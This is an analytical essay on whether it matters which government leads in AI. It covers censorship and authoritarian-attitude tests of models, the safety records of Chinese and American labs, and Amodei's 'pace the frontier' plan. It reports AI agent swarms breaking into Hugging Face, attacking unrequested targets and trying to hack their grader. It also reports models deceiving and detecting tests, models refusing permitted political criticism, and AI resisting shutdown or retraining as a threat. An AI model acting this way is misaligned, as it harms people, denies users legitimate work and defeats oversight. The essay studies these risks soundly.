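A model can repeat the CCP's position on Taiwan without favouring authoritarian rule in general. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States for authoritarian attitudes, such as submission to authority and support for harming people whom the authorities condemn. One test asked the models to respond in their own words to statements from questionnaires that psychologists had designed for people. These are some of the results:

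| Model | Country or region | Authoritarian responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 17% |
| GPT-5 Mini | United States | 23% |
| Qwen3 30B | China | 40% |
| EuroLLM 9B | European Union | 52% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | United States | 52% |
| GigaChat 20B | Russia | 79% |

Einwiller and colleagues concluded that a model's origin did not predict how authoritarian it was, though the margins of error are wide and the rates were much lower on realistic writing tasks. They included only two Chinese models and asked every question in English, in which Chinese models usually show less of the CCP's influence. They also describe an earlier test by Piedrahita and colleagues, which used a 1950 questionnaire and opinions of world leaders and found that models generally favoured democratic values.

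Models from democracies don't reliably resist authoritarian propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts based on harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral, spread the claim about 91% of the time, compared with 62% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 45% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Chinese models differed from the others mainly on factually grounded claims that were critical of China. All the Chinese models except GLM 5.2 were 55 to 78 percentage points less willing to write posts based on those claims than on harmless political claims.

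American models have applied other countries' censorship to users outside those countries. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that researchers at the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, worked from Australia and asked ten models, most of them American, for political criticism of leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so this kind of censorship is avoidable.

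### Whether developers can remove it

Some of a government's influence on an AI model is in the weights, so people who download the model don't escape it as they would a filter on a website. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that DeepSeek-R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to models that developers distil from it. Even an American base model could acquire Chinese restrictions this way. Chinese companies also distil American models, so some of their systems have presumably picked up American habits.

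Developers can train some of the censorship away. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics that the CCP censors. But *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that other developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's guidance, which affects how a model describes events as well as what it refuses to answer.

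DeepSeek's own training had moved its models in the opposite direction. China Media Project (2025) found that V3 gave complete answers to sensitive questions in Chinese 52% of the time, while the first version of R1 did so 30% of the time. A later update more often gave short, evasive answers that read like party statements. A model's political answers can therefore change within months, in either direction, depending on who trains it.

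### From answers to actions

Nearly all these tests measure what chatbots say, mostly about subjects governments care about, whereas the regime claim is about what a far more capable system would do with power. A system's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square reveals little about how it would treat a defeated country, or whether it would help a general overthrow a president. DeepSeek's reasoning suggests that some political training only changes what a model will say in public, as censorship does with people.

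Researchers have also tried to study the question of power more directly. In *Hawkish AI*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave DeepSeek's model more than 400 international crisis scenarios and found that its preferences resembled those of models prone to escalation. Earlier tests had found that some American models were prone to escalation too. Choosing an option in a written crisis is also very different from commanding an army, and advanced models can often tell when they are being tested.

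Training a model on a narrow political subject might affect its behaviour on other subjects. CEIAS cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Serious weaknesses became up to 50% more likely when the request mentioned a politically sensitive detail, such as that the customer was in Tibet. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this. It could be an accidental result of training the model to treat certain subjects as dangerous. A similar flaw would be far more serious in a system that ran weapons or power grids.

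### Whose values a winning AI would have

If developers fail to solve alignment, as Tegmark expects, a very powerful AI might pursue goals that neither government chose. The political content of its training would then hardly matter, because the system could express socialist or liberal values perfectly during tests and pursue something else once it had power.

If the AI obeys whoever is operating it, the operator's values decide how it is used. Harari assumed this obedience, and Davidson and colleagues' scenario of a coup by openly loyal AI depends on it. Present models are already easy to steer. Einwiller and colleagues found that a simple instruction to be authoritarian made 15 of the 17 models they tested more authoritarian, including models from democracies. If AI is obedient, it matters a great deal whether a democracy or an autocracy controls it. Obedience also makes theft more dangerous,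 because a dictatorship could use a stolen American model without changing the model's politics.

Developers might instead give AI values that limit what it will do for anyone. Anthropic takes this approach in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out the character and values it wants the model to have. The company wants Claude to refuse to help any person or group seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If this worked, the model could refuse to help a would-be dictator in either country, and who built it would matter more than who was using it.

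A government could use the same method to protect its own rule. The CCP might train a powerful AI to value one-party government and put it in charge of choosing future leaders, much as Finnveden and colleagues imagined a dictator preserving a set of values. Absorbed values would strengthen the regime claim most in this case, because the party's politics could outlast everyone who now believes in them. But Chinese developers haven't yet got their models to follow the party line consistently. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with far fewer CCP talking points in English than in Chinese, though its developer may not have tried very hard in English. A ruler would need much more reliable training before trusting an AI to choose successors.

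An AI that can refuse a dictator can also refuse an elected government. The Pentagon had a similar worry about Claude, and the appeals court in Washington thought it reasonable. Anthropic tries to limit the danger by training Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. Claude is therefore supposed to refuse to take part in a seizure of power, but it is not supposed to resist retraining. A government that had the weights could retrain the model until it complied, much as Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's model for a better purpose. It could also switch to a more obedient model. Claude's refusal would protect people only if courts, the law or the developer could stop the government from doing either.

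## Whether a Chinese-led outcome would be worse, 2025–2026

If AI obeys whoever operates it, the regime claim depends on what the American and Chinese governments would do with it. Many people who want an American lead assume that Chinese AGI would be worse. In April 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong who was a citizen of neither country asked them to justify that assumption, in a post titled *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* ("USG" is the US government). The user accepted, for the sake of argument, that AGI would serve the national interest of whichever great power built it, and asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under each.

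Nearly four in five people are citizens of neither the United States nor China, so a moral case for an American victory has to show that it would be better for them too, not only that America is a better place to live. Foreigners can't vote in American elections, so American democracy would protect them only indirectly, for example if voters, judges or journalists objected to how the government treated them.

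### Values in the long run

One non-American supporter of an American lead tried to assess a future under the CCP, mostly by how well people's lives would go, and reached a more favorable view than most. Like Scott Alexander, the writer thought that a ruler with superintelligence might not have to fear revolts. The party might then tolerate criticism that it punishes today, and use tiny drones to stop anyone who attempted violence. Superintelligence might also let a government plan an economy centrally without another disaster like the Great Leap Forward, the 1958–62 campaign that caused a famine and tens of millions of deaths.

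This writer also conceded, less convincingly, that if trillions of people live in the future and most of them are culturally Han Chinese, the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans in this century will be a tiny part of the total. The arithmetic may be right, but the writer treats the harm as over once a culture has been erased. The writer acknowledged that the future would look considerably worse to anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake.

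The writer also doubted the hopeful prediction about repression, because past authoritarian governments rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure. But the writer still preferred an American lead, mainly because the world might miss out on a much better future under a Chinese one. Over recent centuries, people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously. The writer thought most of this progress had begun in the West, and expected more of it where people can challenge official beliefs. If the best possible future depends on moral ideas that nobody has had yet, a society that can't question Xi Jinping Thought may never find them.

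Data on public attitudes only weakly supports the argument that a Chinese-led outcome would be worse. China ranked last of 24 countries for charitable giving, at 0.03% of GDP compared with 1.44% in the United States, but Chinese people expect families and the government to do much of what charities do elsewhere. In an online survey, about 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of Americans consistently endorsed making some people suffer unbearable pain forever. The researchers had excluded nearly two-thirds of all participants for failing attention checks and similar problems, so the difference may not be reliable. Ordinary people's attitudes also matter less in a country where they can't choose their rulers.

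Some critics thought the writer was wrong to assume that the CCP's values would stay the same, since the party's outlook has changed dramatically several times, as when it went from Mao's revolution to market reforms within a few years. But those reforms began only after Mao died, and an AI that preserved a ruler's wishes could prevent that kind of change.

The argument about moral progress also affects the earlier break-even calculation, in which racing was worth it only if an autocratic win was worth less than 0.31 times as much as a democratic one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an excellent future is worth 10 and a decent one is worth 1. If a democratic winner has a 30% chance of reaching the excellent future and otherwise reaches the decent one, its victory is worth 3.7 on average. An autocratic winner that always reaches the decent future is worth 1, or 0.27 times as much, so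 racing is worth it. But nobody knows these chances to within five percentage points, and if the autocracy has even a 5% chance of reaching the excellent future, its victory is worth 1.45, or 0.39 times as much, and racing is no longer worth it.

### Exposing and fixing mistakes

Condoleezza Rice, US secretary of state under George W. Bush, has argued that open societies expose their failures and fix them. A forum commenter similarly argued that if the CCP controlled AGI, the world would be less likely to hear about reckless decisions or early accidents. The commenter cited the party's suppression of information about COVID-19 as a precedent.

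The first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic fit this argument well. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates about patients with a disease like SARS. Police reprimanded him four days later for spreading rumours. On 11 January a laboratory in Shanghai published the virus's genome without permission, and the authorities closed the laboratory the next day for "rectification". Officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

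The United States was better at exposing failures than at fixing them. In February 2020 the government's own test kits didn't work properly, and the country had very few tests for most of the month. Laboratories and journalists made this public, and by the end of the month regulators were letting other laboratories use their own tests. But more than a million Americans eventually died, while China's lockdowns kept deaths far lower for almost three years. China then abandoned the lockdowns abruptly after protests in late 2022, without having vaccinated enough old people. Independent researchers estimated that well over a million people died within about two months, but the Chinese government reported only about 80,000 deaths.

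An open society therefore has a clear advantage when the priority is to discover a problem quickly, such as an AI system starting to deceive its developers. This advantage is smaller when people know about a danger but disagree about what to do. It also depends on AI development being open to scrutiny. Another forum reply called the two countries "equally opaque" because leading AI companies publish little wherever they are. American employees can at least talk to journalists or sue, but a classified government project would make both much harder.

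### Sharing the wealth

Forum commenters who favoured China often predicted that it would share the wealth from AI more fairly. One commenter pointed out that American wages had stagnated while the richest people gained, and trusted the CCP to keep big business under control. If American owners of AI no longer needed workers, they might leave everyone else with a small basic income and no power.

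The Chinese Communist Party is less generous with welfare than its name might suggest. Xi has campaigned for "common prosperity", but he has also warned against "welfarism", by which he means benefits that make people lazy. During slowdowns his government has preferred investing in industry to giving households money. In 2025 the minimum state pension for people outside the main employees' scheme, most of them rural, was 143 yuan a month, or about $20. The government might become more generous if it became much richer, but its citizens couldn't make it do so.

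If the United States led, Americans could vote for a party that promised to redistribute the wealth from AI, and mass unemployment would give them a strong reason to. This is an advantage over a Chinese-led outcome as long as elections still decide who governs, but only for Americans. Nigerians and Peruvians would depend on the generosity of foreigners whichever country led. They couldn't count on much from the United States either, because the Trump administration dismantled the country's main foreign aid agency in 2025.

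### Conduct abroad

A government that thinks its values are right only for its own people might leave others alone. One forum commenter imagined a Chinese AI that considered Confucian ideas good for China and didn't care what foreigners believed, and an American AI that wanted everyone to live in a democracy. The commenter preferred American values but feared that belief in universal values made world domination more likely.

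Recent wars give some support to the view that a Chinese-led outcome would be no worse than an American-led one. China hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has fought several, including the invasion of Iraq in 2003. But China was much weaker than the United States for most of that time, so its restraint may have come from a lack of opportunity, and it still threatens Taiwan.

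Supporters of the United States pointed to its restraint when it alone had nuclear weapons, and to the alliances that had made many other countries safer and richer. They also thought foreigners would have more advocates in the United States, because Americans have family ties to almost every country, whereas more than 90% of China's people are Han Chinese. Several admitted that the argument from alliances had been stronger before Trump's second term. Gallup has found that more people around the world disapprove than approve of American leadership, and the same is true of Chinese leadership, so many of the people affected wouldn't choose either country.

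### Would the party stop a dangerous AI?

One argument for China is that the CCP's determination to stay in power may make it cautious about AI. In May 2025 Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the party's leaders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the leaders were very afraid of someone using AI to take power from them. He pointed to a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier he thought would oversee AGI, which he summarised as a warning against going all out on AI without knowing where the brakes were. Shih expected the party to put people in every government agency and company that used advanced AI, ready to stop it. He was "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek could already shut its AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team.

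An essay of June 2026 used Shih's account to reverse the usual argument. If Amodei is right that powerful AI will be like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", it argued, the CCP should see that AI as a potential invader, and the more obsessed the party is with power, the more it can be trusted to stop an AI that might take power for itself. The essay also cited China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and court rulings that stopped Chinese companies from firing workers just because AI could do their jobs. It still leaned slightly towards an American victory but concluded that a Chinese one "wouldn't be much worse".

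Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, agrees that the party will "resolutely thwart any threat to its enduring dominance" from superintelligent machines. He thinks open societies have no institution with enough authority to do the same, and can only hope that AI companies slow down voluntarily.

The argument is plausible about the party's motives, but most of the evidence is about people using AI against the party, and very little is about AI acting for itself. When Patel asked what would make officials shut AI down, Shih's example was AI spreading material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than censors could remove it. In September 2026, China's state security minister listed threats that included political rumours, cyberattacks and foreign spies. Court rulings about jobs show that the party cares about unemployment, which is a different problem. A misaligned AI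 that said everything the censors wanted might get past all of these checks.

Chinese officials seem to be paying more attention to loss of control over AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about it in a framework from the country's most influential AI standards body. In July 2026 Xi used the phrase "loss of control" in a speech about AI, apparently for the first time in public, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. Its contributors weren't sure that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. A think tank under the industry ministry had ranked loss of control as only a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

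Officials who want to stop a dangerous AI must also be able to recognise one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries the people with authority over AI lack the expertise to test the most advanced models. They would have to rely on engineers and junior officials, who might prefer to hide a problem. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests to please their superiors, and the state took grain that starving villagers needed. Li Wenliang's treatment showed more recently what can happen to people who raise the alarm. The June 2026 essay acknowledges this weakness, noting that a Chinese whistleblower would have to "speak 'up' not 'out'" and hope that someone at the top wanted to listen.

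The party might also hear the warning and carry on. Shih said the party was "very enthusiastic" about DeepSeek and would give the company money and help it get chips. If Chinese leaders thought that pausing would let the United States dominate them, their fear of losing power would give them a reason to continue as well as a reason to pause.

### The safety record of Chinese companies

A ruler can shut down a dangerous AI system only if somebody finds the danger first, and Chinese companies publish little evidence that they are looking. Anthropic reported that in 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests of whether their models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some may have tested more than they disclosed.

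American companies got the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, although the institute called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that no Chinese company had kept the safety promises it made at the 2024 Seoul summit, while companies elsewhere had kept theirs only in part. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that state-linked testers have found serious risks in Chinese models but usually don't say which models. The government may know more, but customers and outside researchers can't press a company to fix a problem without knowing which company's model has it.

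Some Chinese companies became more careful in 2026. In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to do more safety work because the model was so good at hacking (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). ByteDance set up a new safety department that autumn, and Moonshot limited Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. These steps deal mostly with misuse. Concordia's tests of frontier models in early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A state-backed tester has since added deception and loss of control to its benchmark (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*).

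Some people suspect that censorship makes Chinese models more dangerous by teaching them to deceive. The June 2026 essay found no evidence of this. In one comparison, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, 14.5%, while two open-weight OpenAI models had rates of 47% and 59%. That comparison didn't include the best American models, and an older test found that Claude was better at deceiving than any of the Chinese models tested.

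On the public evidence, American companies are somewhat more careful than Chinese ones, but it is hard to say how much this reduces the danger. One person on the forum imagined a 15% chance of disaster if the United States led and a 22% chance if China did. That difference would be a good reason to prefer an American lead, unless trying harder to win raised the American risk by more than seven percentage points.

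### The party, autocracy and the people in charge

Some evidence against the CCP doesn't apply to autocracies in general. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, argues that the worst risks of Chinese AI come from a party that "does not tolerate independent power centers" and can make any company serve it. Many dictatorships have much weaker control over business. Remler also thinks the party's eagerness to spread AI shows that it is confident in its control, which is hard to reconcile with Shih's view that the party fears AI.

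Taiwan shares much of China's culture and is a liberal democracy, so the CCP's record is not evidence against Chinese culture. One forum reply cited a 2011 study by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who used surveys from 87 countries to compare support for personal freedom, gender equality and democracy. The gap between Asia and the West disappeared once he took account of education and access to knowledge, and Japan scored higher than the United States. This suggests that a democratic China might use AI very differently, and that people weaken their argument when they say "China" but mean the CCP.

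The best evidence about autocracy in general comes from comparing many countries. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. He also pointed out that democratic India did less than China about ordinary hunger and disease, which killed enormous numbers of Indians. Democracies seem to be better at preventing disasters that make headlines than at dealing with slow, familiar harms. That strength would help with an AI accident, but less with the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

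Several people on the forum thought the case for the United States had been good under earlier presidents, but they trusted neither Trump nor Xi with superintelligence. One reply noted that Trump would leave office in less than four years. Xi has no term limit, so this is an advantage for the United States if the important decisions come after January 2029.

### A permanent win or a temporary lead

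Most of these comparisons imagine one government ruling the future. Another person on the forum thought the usual choice was much narrower, perhaps between China getting AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States and getting it 3 to 6 months after. The CCP gets AGI in both cases, so comparing two world governments matters only if those few months decide who rules.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that it is a big leap from China keeping up in AI to repression becoming permanent around the world. He notes that electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. People also once expected the internet to spread democracy everywhere, and he suspects that they are now making the opposite mistake. His historical argument is weaker if AI speeds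 up its own development, which electricity couldn't do.

How long China led would change what mattered:

| Concern | If China leads for a few years | If China wins permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | Just as serious, since one accident could be enough | Just as serious |
| Coercion of other countries | Serious, but they could later catch up | Nobody could resist |
| Unfair sharing of wealth | Mostly a problem for people in China | A problem for everyone |
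| Less moral progress | A small loss, since other societies would carry on | Possibly the largest loss of all |

Unlike the argument from the safety record, the argument from moral progress therefore depends on a permanent win. Someone who doubts that anyone could make a victory permanent can still prefer an American lead because American companies test their models more thoroughly, but only for as long as those companies keep doing so.

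The comparison also depends on how quickly one side could win permanently. If it took 20 years, several presidents and perhaps several Chinese leaders would shape the result, and the American system's ability to replace bad leaders would matter a great deal. If it took one year, the result would depend much more on whoever was in office. The case for racing is most urgent when people expect a quick and permanent win, but voters would then have the least time to correct a mistake.

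## Slowing down without giving up the lead, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that all AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly and use the extra time to make the models safer. Three months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared frontier AI to cars and aircraft and asked mainly for mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous releases.

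### Why Amodei changed his mind

His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. His second was that he feared this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that other companies, including his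 own, had had similar but milder incidents.

In 2023, Amodei had seen little point in a pause because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. He wrote that studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers have something to study. He believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

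His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

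### China as a limit on slowing down

Amodei thought companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the CCP. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he predicted that those projects would take the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if the projects avoided an accident, he thought they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

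Amodei kept the claim that it matters which regime leads, but used it differently from the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The commission wanted America to go faster, while Amodei used the danger of a Chinese lead to work out how much America could slow down without letting China get ahead. Aschenbrenner had also wanted to use part of a lead for safety, but only after America had built a much larger one. Amodei wanted to start using the existing lead.

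Read strictly, the rule forbids slowing down by more than the lead, no matter how dangerous AI turns out to be. Amodei's position is slightly less strict, since he wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose that American companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. Each month the Americans make half a month's progress and the Chinese make a whole month's, so the lead shrinks by half a month. The two sides are level after 12 months. In general,

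months until level = lead ÷ (rival's speed − leader's speed),

where full speed is 1.

During those 12 months the Americans make six months' progress, so they gain six extra months for safety work. Other speeds give the same gain. Stopping completely would use up the lead in six months, and going at three-quarters speed would use it up in 24, but either would delay American progress by six months in total. As long as the rival stays at full speed, the leader can't delay by more than its lead without falling behind.

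If a government used its whole lead to slow down, the two sides would be level, which is when each has the most reason to cut corners. A government with a six-month lead that wanted to keep three months in reserve could delay by only three months.

The result changes a great deal if the rival's speed changes, or if the rival steals something. In each of these invented cases, the leader goes at half speed:

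| What happens | Lead at the start | Rival's speed | Months until level | Extra months for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 6 months | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| The rival steals four months' progress | 2 months | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Half of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader | 6 months | 0.75 | 24 | 12 |
| Tighter chip controls slow the rival | 6 months | 0.6 | 60 | 30 |
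| Looser chip controls speed the rival up | 6 months | 1.25 | 8 | 4 |

In the copying example, half of the rival's progress continues as before, and the other half slows to the leader's speed. *America First* suggests that slowing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere for this reason, though it describes this as speculation. A company can't overtake the leader by copying alone, because once it has caught up it has nothing left to copy. Stealing a finished model is worse for the leader, since it can remove most of the lead at once.

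This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026) that the present gap matters less than what it would become if America slowed down. They divide China's capabilities into those it develops with its own chips, researchers and data, and those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other means. They focus on distillation because it may contribute a lot and should be easier to stop than the others. Without copying, the rival in the third example would move at half its original speed, and a leader at half speed would never lose its lead.

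### Estimates of the lead

Most recent estimates put American models six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. In November, Dan Wang, a writer on China, gave that range in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ahmed says export controls and a crackdown on distillation may be widening the gap.

China Daily's 3% figure measures the difference in performance, which has no fixed conversion into months. If both countries' models can answer most questions on a test, a large difference on the hardest ones hardly changes the overall score. That would explain why the best Chinese model fell so far down one index when its testers added harder tasks. These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can use, so they miss any lead or lag in unreleased models.

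The American lead looks larger when measured by computing power. Wang estimates that the US has about seven times as much as China, not far below the tenfold advantage that *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated with a lead of one to two years. Chinese models are closer to American ones than this would predict, probably because of some combination of copying and more efficient training.

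Six to nine months seems the best estimate of the American lead over China in public models. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but by his own rule the United States can slow down by less than a year unless something also slows China. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May would have been long enough.

### The advantage in computing power

*Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, is more optimistic. Parrack thinks America's computing power, about nine times China's, matters more than its lead of a few months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a similar Chinese one, and Parrack estimates that its research might go about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the computing advantage because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

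If that is right, an American company could slow to 53% of its full speed and still keep up with its Chinese rival, using the remaining computing power for safety and security. Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China in its economy or armed forces.

The estimate of 1.9 is hard to reconcile with recent history. A company that worked nearly twice as fast as its rivals should have pulled far ahead by now, yet Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders. Copying may have made up the difference. The advantage may also grow as AI does more of the research, since a company with more chips can then run more AI researchers. Parrack (2026) considers several ways the argument could fail in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, including that China might combine its companies' computing power while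 the United States can't.

Parrack also questions whether companies would lose much time by going slower. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had to tell more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. It would also give companies time to protect their models from spies. Parrack thinks the American lead can't be relied on at all without that protection.

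### Part 2

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his plan into proposals for American law. He again rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wanted Congress to require:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
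2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by making companies wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one.
5. The government would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

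Amodei suggested an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic would meanwhile try a 14-day wait. It had also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much difference these measures would make. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

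| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimated that Anthropic's postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. All these figures come from a model with very uncertain inputs. The figure for the legal waiting period also assumes that the period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

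The delay from Anthropic's own measures is tiny compared with a lead of six to nine months, so it can hardly put China ahead. But the legal waiting period could use up more than half of a six-month lead if China kept going at full speed.

The critics most worried about losing control thought all this was far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from an extremely dangerous system, in which case waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 12 weeks.

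Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. But if China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". This last resort is close to Amodei's rule, and the two disagree mainly about whether to try a pause and a deal first.

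### Losing to China

President Trump answered the September essay with posts that included his slogan that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of both. Inspectors can't withdraw a model that anyone can download, so strict rules might stop American companies from releasing open models while Chinese ones spread. People had downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's open model, three billion times in six months.

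This is a disadvantage if the contest is for customers and influence, but it matters less if it is for superintelligence, because giving away a powerful model would also give it to China.

In *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril, argues that falling behind would be worse than it was in the Cold War. The United States could always have caught up with Soviet missiles by building more of its own, but if better AI builds better AI, a country that loses the lead may never recover it. This is an argument against letting China overtake the United States, which Amodei also opposes. It doesn't show that the United States can't use some of its lead to slow down. If leads really do grow by themselves, a country that is ahead should be able to slow down a little and stay ahead. Thiessen's column attacks a "nuclear-style freeze",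 which Amodei did not propose.

Amodei wrote that he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. But Bessent wanted the United States to set the world's standards, while Amodei thought the American lead gave the country room to slow down.

### Who would set the pace

Amodei's competitors received his proposal more warmly than the White House did. Within a day, Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave it more cautious support. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella was also in favour, but that two days before the essay, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against slowing down. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, which would need fewer of them if they did less research.

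Broad support from the industry doesn't settle whether the industry should be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing and that his proposals all suit his company. Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, and could earn several times as much by joining it, might become more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron.

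Part 2 answers some of this. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wanted the law to require evaluators at every frontier company. But Karpf's point about pay would still apply, and so would the conflict of interest over China. If companies may slow down only by as much as America leads, someone has to decide how large the lead is, and a company that wanted to go faster could pick a test on which China looked close.

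### A lead in what?

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never defines a "lead". One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots, more factories using AI or better drones. A small advantage on a test might also disappear with the next release. Bauschard would ask whether a particular gap lets one side do something the other can't defend against, such as a cyberattack that disables its weapons.

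This is a serious problem for a rule that uses the lead to set a speed limit. America could slow down by six to nine months without falling behind if the lead is measured by public models, but it might have no lead in the use of AI in factories. A government could deal with this by measuring only the few capabilities that matter most for war and for AI research, but it would have to estimate some of China's from secret intelligence.

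Bauschard also notices that Amodei warns AI might escape human control, but then describes Chinese AI as an obedient weapon of the Chinese state. Amodei partly avoids this inconsistency by naming an accident in China and a Chinese military victory as separate dangers. But a state that rushes is less likely to end up with AI it can use, so the two dangers can't both be at their worst.

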